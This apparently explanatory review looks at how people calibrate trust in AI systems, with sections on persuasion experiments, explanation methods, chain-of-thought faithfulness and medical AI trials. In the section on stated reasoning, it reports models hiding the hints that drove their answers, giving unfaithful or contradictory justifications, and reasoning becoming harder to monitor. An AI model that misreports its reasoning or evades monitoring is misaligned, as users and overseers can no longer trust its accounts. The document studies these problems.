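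The researchers found five pairs of real conversations for comparison. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally unhelpful, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Half saw the more understandable mistakes, and half saw the stranger ones. The stranger mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their stated trust by 75% more. When participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen the understandable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones.

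Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about six) asked Dewey a question. These numbers are so small that the effect on actual use is uncertain, though the effect on beliefs is clearer.

It is harder to say whether those beliefs were unreasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey measures similarity between texts in its own way and that users find most of its answers helpful, so a bizarre mistake need not mean that it is a bad chatbot. But they did not compare several chatbots to find out whether the ones that make bizarre mistakes are less accurate in general, and a parent who had never used Dewey could not know this either.

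### An experiment in which easy mistakes mattered little

Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off too, but found that they made little difference. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

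More failures lowered bids, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants bid 23 cents on average after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The experiment could probably have detected a gap of 5 cents, but an effect of 2 or 3 cents remains possible, which would be about the same as the effect of two extra failures.

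This result might differ from those of Dreyfuss and Raux for several reasons. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people do not mind an unusual pattern of mistakes if they can see it clearly. People rely on calculators without hesitation, although calculators excel at arithmetic but do little else. In this experiment, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and all the failures fell at one end, so participants could easily see what the tool was bad at. Dewey's users could not learn such a pattern from two odd answers.

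The two experiments also gave participants different evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux showed people a single result in their mathematics experiment, but people who saw the drawing tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. In the worked example, an agent that fails one easy task and solves one hard task has a 27% chance of being strong, compared with 11% after the easy failure alone. An agent that solves the easy task and fails the hard one has a 44% chance. The gap is smaller than before, and it disappears in the Rasch model, a standard model for scoring tests. If everyone attempts the same ten problems, that model's estimate of ability depends only on the number of correct answers. Participants could therefore have projected human difficulty onto the drawing tool and still made similar bids in both groups.

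Strange mistakes may change what people think of a machine more readily than what they will pay for it. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be, and easy failures did reduce these expectations more than hard ones. The effect was small, and the researchers had not set out to test it.

Together, the experiments support the idea that people project human strengths and weaknesses onto a system when they have seen little of it. They do not show that people always judge a system harshly for strange mistakes or are unable to learn its weak points when the evidence is clear.

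### From one answer to the next

Most people judge a chatbot on a few questions of their own choosing and then decide what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from the answers they see. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and literature.

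For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a program to predict many of them from the text of the two questions. People may see a correct answer in college physics as a good sign for elementary mathematics but as irrelevant to Japanese literature.

The researchers use two imaginary models to show how this can go wrong. Both can do arithmetic. The better one can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who sees it solve an advanced problem may trust it with all of mathematics. Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the weaker model only the arithmetic, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the better model all 300, and it answers 200 correctly and 100 wrongly. The extra correct answers are worth having if mistakes do little harm, but if a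 wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user would have done better with the weaker model.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used their data to simulate which questions people would give to real models. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but those such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones when mistakes did serious harm, because people drew overconfident conclusions from a short exchange. The simulation used models from 2024 or earlier. A newer model with fewer gaps in its abilities would give people fewer chances to make this error, but it may also make them less careful about the gaps that remain.

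People seem to generalise more when they use one assistant for several jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to use an AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between the jobs. When a participant's final estimate of its accuracy on one job was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next job was 3 to 4 points higher. Vafa's participants may have generalised less because they had seen only one answer from an unnamed model.

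Participants in this experiment also learned slowly, moving their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified. How much they relied on the assistant depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was, so a belief they formed when it checked grammar could later affect whether they accepted its travel plans.

### Predicting what a machine will choose

Each question in these experiments had a right answer, but when people ask an AI system to invest money or divide it between others, the best choice depends on what they want. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked participants to make decisions about risk, about waiting for a larger payment, about sharing, and in strategic games. Participants then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were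 close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Predictions also leaned towards each participant's own choice, so a cautious person expected a more cautious machine than a gambler did. He and colleagues describe the prediction as

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (machine's choice − average human choice).

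Here ρ is how far people project themselves onto the machine, and r is how far they recognise that it differs from people in general. Suppose an investor would put $80 into a risky fund, the average person $50, and the machine $20. If ρ and r are both 0.5, the investor will expect the machine to put in $50. An investor with accurate beliefs (ρ = 0 and r = 1) would expect $20 and might decide not to delegate.

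In this model, a better machine can leave people worse off. If its choices move somewhat closer to what people want, users who had sensibly made their own decisions may start delegating to it, because they overestimate how close those choices are to what they want.

Future models may choose more as people do, which would make it less of a mistake to expect them to choose like people in general. People's tendency to expect a machine to choose as they themselves would is likely to last longer. If a cautious person and a gambler predict different answers from the same machine to the same question, they cannot both be right, however good the machine is. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better, and they projected their own choices onto it about as much as other participants did.

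People projected themselves onto other humans about as much as onto machines, but they predicted human choices much more accurately. Putting oneself in another's place therefore seems to be a better way to predict people than machines.

### Learning from feedback

People who are learning to judge a machine may need the same quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought experts need. Jones, Wong and colleagues varied that feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, facts and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it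 always disagreed with the participant.

In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one that the participant had been most confident about and had answered correctly, so the assistant was always arguing for a mistake. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each question. Some participants saw only a one-line hint from the assistant instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many changed their answer to the wrong one:

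| | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people learned from just four questions to be wary of an inaccurate assistant. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time still talked almost half of them out of a correct answer they had been sure of. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.)

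The 67% figure also shows a drawback of a good record. Feedback had given those participants good reason to rely on the assistant, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. They had learned how often it was right, but they could not have learned from its first four answers when it would fail.

Participants in two earlier experiments had been unsure about the fifth question. With feedback, the assistant changed the minds of 95% of them if its first four answers had been right and 61% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Most people therefore followed the assistant on a question they found difficult, even when they knew it had just made four mistakes in a row. This is nearly the opposite of algorithm aversion, perhaps because Dietvorst's statistical models could not produce arguments for their answers.

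The conversations were an unusually hard test, because the assistant was trying to persuade people and most chatbots are not designed to defend a wrong answer. But how trust developed is relevant to ordinary use. Reliance was high from the first question and fell only when people learned of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin warily and gain confidence as the assistant proved reliable.

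A further experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. Across all five questions, GPT-5 persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A perfect record made GPT-5 more persuasive on the last question, where it persuaded participants 90% of the time, compared with 55% if it had been right only half of the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to show that a good record helped.

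The human advisers' success depended more on whether their answer was true. They succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one, and they did worst with false answers they did not believe. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The experiment was too small to establish that people detect falsehoods better in humans than in GPT-5, but it suggests that demeanour, which helps people judge a stranger, may be less useful with a machine that argues equally fluently for either side. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers'.

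Many real uses of AI resemble the conditions without feedback. People usually consult a chatbot about things they do not know, so they may not notice a wrong answer. A bad investment may take years to show, and can then have several causes. A question about a family quarrel may never have a settled answer. Practice alone did not help Jones's participants, and someone can use a system every day for a year without learning where it fails. (Clinicians often do learn what happened to a patient, though sometimes too late to help.)

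### What people say and what they do

What people say about trusting AI is an uncertain guide to how they use it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and her co-authors at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% said they were willing to trust it.

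This can be consistent. A person can sensibly use a chatbot to draft emails but refuse to let one choose a medical treatment, and a question about AI in general covers both. Some regular users may also check what AI tells them, but the survey relied on people's own accounts of their use, so it could not establish how many did.

Experiments can compare people's opinions of an assistant directly with their behaviour. In the earlier of Jones's experiments without feedback, participants rated how often each assistant said incorrect things on a seven-point scale. They gave the accurate assistant 3.0 and the inaccurate one 4.0, so they had noticed some difference, yet they followed both equally often. Opinions and behaviour also differed widely when people did receive feedback. They rated the assistant that had always been wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it had just changed the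 minds of 61% of them.

Those participants were also poor at working out why the assistant had been wrong. They thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. The distinction matters because a user can avoid the topics on which an assistant is ignorant, but one told to mislead could do so on any topic.

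## Whether explanations tell people when to rely on a system

Participants in Jones's experiments could learn from an assistant's perfect record how often it had been right, but not when it would be wrong. An explanation should provide that information, because it concerns the particular case. It matters both how accurately the explanation describes what produced the output (faithfulness) and whether it leads readers to accept right answers and reject wrong ones (usefulness).

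An explanation can be faithful to how a system reached its answer without helping people decide whether to rely on that answer, or the reverse. A printout of every weight and sum in a neural network would be perfectly faithful but no help to a doctor. If a student copies an answer from a friend and then works out a valid proof of it, the proof is a misleading account of where the answer came from, but anyone who can follow it can safely accept the answer.

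### How the main kinds of explanation work

Feature attribution divides a system's output among the facts that went into it. Suppose that a program puts an average patient's risk of dying at 10%. It gives 15% to a patient who is old but otherwise average, 20% to one whose only unusual feature is low blood oxygen, and 45% to one with both. An additive explanation has to share the extra 35 points between age and oxygen. If age goes in first, it gets 5 points and oxygen gets 30. If oxygen goes in first, it gets 10 and age gets 25. A popular method called Shapley values averages the two orders:

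45% = 10% (average patient) + 15% (age) + 20% (low oxygen).

The sum is exact, but a doctor could easily misread it. If the patient's oxygen were normal, the program's estimate would fall by 30 points, not 20, because the program adds extra points when the two problems occur together. Another popular method, LIME, makes many small changes to the input, such as deleting words from a review, and fits a simple weighted sum to the system's answers. The weights it reports describe that sum, not the system itself, which is why Rudin objects that such explanations must be wrong somewhere.

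Heat maps, including the saliency maps that Rudin criticises, apply the same idea to images. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. But a bright patch over the heart on a chest X-ray could mean that the program responded to an enlarged heart or to a pacemaker.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, as when the car insurer tells a driver that fewer night trips would have earned her the cheapest rate. Anyone with access to the system can test this by running the altered case. However, many different changes might reverse the same decision, and the explanation usually mentions only one or two. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 118 people without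 medical expertise saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of attribution. Those who saw the counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

A language model's chain of thought differs from all these explanations because the model writes it before the answer. The model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the reasoning can help produce the answer. But the answer also depends on the question and on calculations inside the model, which the text may leave out.

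### Explanations and agreement

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these experiments the AI alone would have done better than the people using it. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right on their own, the AI got 87%, and the two together got 75%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not they understood the explanation.

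Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on examples where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the reasoning questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the recommendation scored 88%. No type of explanation led to significantly higher accuracy than the recommendation and confidence alone on any task, even when a person had picked the phrases to highlight.

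This was partly because the explanations had opposite effects on different cases. On the beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the recommended answer tended to make participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose that the AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and that an explanation raises the share of its right answers that people accept from 90% to 95%, and the share of its wrong answers that they accept from 50% to 70%. The share of correct final decisions is then

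without the explanation: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 82%

with the explanation: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%.

People agree with the AI more, catch fewer of its mistakes, and score the same. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise the score from 88% to about 92%. Explanations would then seem to help, even though people would still be catching fewer mistakes.

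The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people found those reviews easy, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. The researchers also had the AI give reasons for its two most likely answers whenever it was unsure. This made participants less inclined to agree with doubtful recommendations, but their final decisions did not improve significantly.

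### Experts and heat maps

Online participants have little at stake and no training, so experts might use explanations better. Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her co-authors tested this in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the trial asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decide whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians came from hospitals in 13 states, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). All of them saw an AI system's ratings, and half also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

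Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not prevent this drop, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

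The clinicians were reading case descriptions rather than treating patients, and might have looked more carefully with a patient in front of them. But the benefit of heat maps is small elsewhere too. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Some studies with more favourable results could not have detected harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so greater agreement with the advice could only improve the results.

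Poor design may be part of the problem. Keswani and colleagues cite a finding that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of explanation methods for whether people can understand them, and add that even experts often misread explanations.

### Reasoning that crowds out what people know

A language model's reasoning is easier to read than a heat map, but reading it can lead people to ignore information that only they have. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. Each applicant had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined who was worth hiring. For the first 20 applicants, both the participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit and were told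 that the AI could not. For each applicant, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Different groups saw no AI reasoning, a short version or a long version.

When participants knew more than the AI, they agreed with it 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with short reasoning, and 81.7% with long reasoning. Knowing about personality fit raised accuracy by 18.2 points among those who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with short reasoning, and 15.0 points with long reasoning.

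Some of that difference in accuracy may have arisen because reasoning made participants slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was sensible, and so left them less to gain later. The higher agreement is harder to justify, because participants had already made their own decision and knew that the AI lacked a relevant fact. The task was artificial, though, and an experienced recruiter might be more confident in her own judgement.

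### What the experiments add up to

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To put results from different tasks on a common scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into explanations.

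The results did depend on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people scored 55%, and the two together scored 69%. On identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the machine. If so, the people who most need help deciding when to overrule a system are also the least able to judge its explanations.

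The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 420 papers. Overall, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone).

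This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But those gains also grow when people just follow a machine that is better than they are, so the result does not show that explanations helped anyone catch mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents also did most of the work, from finding papers to extracting the figures, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The finding is a good reason to run new trials of explanations from generative AI, but it is only weak support for using them in a hospital.

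Few researchers measure appropriate reliance directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that did. Explanations and other attempts to improve people's reliance had positive effects in seven, negative in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices as participants.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, which may explain these mixed results. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. For example, highlighting phrases in a beer review saves little effort because a careful reader still has to read the rest.

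To test this idea, the researchers asked people to find the correct one of four exits from a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path from the start to its chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In an experiment with 340 people, the highlighting did not measurably reduce acceptance of wrong answers in small or medium mazes. It did in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where following the highlighted path was much easier than solving the maze unaided.

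Writing the same path as a list of moves ("left, up, right") did not help, since readers had to trace it themselves. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This is good evidence that over-reliance is not inevitable, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. The researchers had made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error, a path that crossed a wall. A faulty argument for a diagnosis has no error that is as easy to see. The highlighted path was also more a solution that people could check, much like a machine-checked proof, than an account of how the AI had found the exit.

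Some ordinary tasks resemble the large maze. If a chatbot says that a 200-page contract allows a tenant to leave early and cites the clause, she can read one page instead of 200 to confirm that the clause exists and matches the chatbot's claim. She cannot tell from that page whether a clause the chatbot did not mention takes the right away.

### Whether a model's stated reasoning is true

Researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers, by introducing an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

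In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. Young (2026) summarises these results in *Lie to Me* and notes that reasoning that left out these hints tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned them, so length is not a sign of honesty. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

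Young ran similar tests on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had swayed a model's answer, the model mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted how often it did this better than its size did. The percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

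A cruder keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. This matters because users often read just the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that services such as ChatGPT and Gemini show users abbreviated reasoning, which may omit the sentence that mentions the hint.

Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also appears without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful (2025)* describes how models can give the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked whether it is shorter, and offer sensible-looking reasons both times. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so. According to Keswani and colleagues, Fazl Barez and his co-authors concluded in 2025 that such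 reasoning is "frequently unfaithful". In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor by reading it.

A model's written reasoning can help people find problems even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that it chose an answer to please the user, the user has a good reason to distrust that answer. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor who reads thousands of transcripts can learn a lot from such admissions, but a user can infer little from a single answer without one.

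### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal numbers instead of relying on its own account. One tool is a probe, a small program that learns from many past answers to recognise a property from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct. Young cites work of this kind that looked for signs of correctness missing from the written reasoning. Researchers can also alter some of the numbers and see whether the answer changes, which is better evidence of what caused the answer.

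For someone facing a single decision, a probe could at most warn that the model's answer may be wrong. The warning would be useful if it appeared for most wrong answers and few right ones, but only testing can establish whether it does, and the results might not hold for unfamiliar cases. The user would be relying on the probe's track record instead of the model's. A warning also gives a doctor nothing to discuss with her patient, because it does not identify which part of the diagnosis is wrong. Outsiders can build probes only if they have access to a model's internal numbers, which companies usually keep private. Nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model produced a particular answer.

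### Grounds for reliance

An explanation gives a reader reason to rely on an answer if it would probably have been less convincing had the answer been wrong. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. If a convincing explanation comes with 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, reading one raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only 81%. The reader may feel much more confident, but almost none of that added confidence is justified. If a convincing explanation instead comes with just 10% of the wrong answers, the chance rises to 97%.

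These percentages depend on the reader as well as the system. A path through a wall looks wrong to anybody, but the clinicians in Jabbour's trial did not see highlighted bone as a warning. Before buying a system, a hospital could measure the percentages for its own staff by showing them explanations for answers already known to be right or wrong and counting how many of each they accepted. Asking staff whether they found the explanations helpful would not measure this.

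Checking an argument is also not enough to show whether a system used a fact it should have ignored. A woman who did not get a job may receive a sound argument for choosing somebody else, but the system could still have marked her down for her sex. She needs a faithful explanation, and the experiments with hints suggest that she cannot count on a language model to give her one. Testers can look for the bias directly by submitting many applications twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and comparing the results. That could expose a general pattern of discrimination, though it might miss bias based on subtler clues to sex, such as the name of a school.

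## Medical decisions, where outcomes can be checked

Submitting job applications twice can expose bias, but an employer cannot learn from it who would have done the job best. Doctors can more often find out whether a decision was right. A tumour that screening misses usually becomes apparent later, and researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI system and compare how they fare. If a good record is ever enough to justify relying on an opaque system, it should be enough in medicine.

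### A trial in breast screening

Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a way to use fewer readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. If one mammogram in ten scores 10, radiologists make 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

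The actual saving was 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, without significantly more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the rates were 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

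The researchers also counted interval cancers, because some of the extra cancers found with AI might be harmless and the program might still miss dangerous ones. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial had to rule out a rate with AI-supported reading more than 20% higher than with double reading. It narrowly did so, as the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* calls this a 12% reduction, but the result is also compatible with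 an 18% increase. The trial is good evidence that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the published rates imply that AI-supported reading found roughly 75 more cancers at screening but left only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused trouble. The European panel thinks the benefit was real, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die as a result.

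Even so, the trial gives a Swedish clinic good reason to rely on the program without knowing why it scored a mammogram 7 rather than 10. It tested the program and the radiologists together, on ordinary women rather than a selected set of old images, and followed the women long enough to count many of the cancers they missed. Hatherley asked for this kind of record of how patients fare when doctors use a system.

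The trial did not test the AI program reading mammograms alone, because a radiologist looked at every one. It also used one program and one make of mammography machine in one country, so its results may not apply elsewhere. Evidence from Germany is encouraging but weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered more than 460,000 women, and radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. However, the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed.

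The software has changed since the trial too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. A clinic can reasonably infer that the update did not make the program worse at these cases, but it cannot assume that radiologists using the new version will get the same results as those in the trial.

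### A sepsis alarm that fell short

Sepsis kills many hospital patients, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software runs the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the ranking measure used for Deep Patient, where guessing scores 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

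Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

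Much of the gap came from different definitions of success. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had dated each case from when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as a clue, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team ignored scores that came after a doctor had acted, since a warning was of little use by then. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

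*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found that the model's performance averaged 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have been relying on results from other patients, measured against a less useful target.

The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that Caruana's team could correct by changing one number, so its failure had little to do with neural networks. Hospitals could not see how it worked because Epic kept it secret. If doctors had been able to read the model and had seen that antibiotics raised the score, they might have spotted the problem before anyone ran a large study.

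Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, which makes it harder to understand than the first, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version did better at all four systems, but Epic had also changed what it was trained to predict, so the added complexity may not explain the improvement.

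A single published figure would still have misled the four health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients who set off an alarm had sepsis. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis had no reliable score before the sepsis began, because the model needs a blood count and the hospital had not yet obtained one. The study did not examine whether the model saved lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

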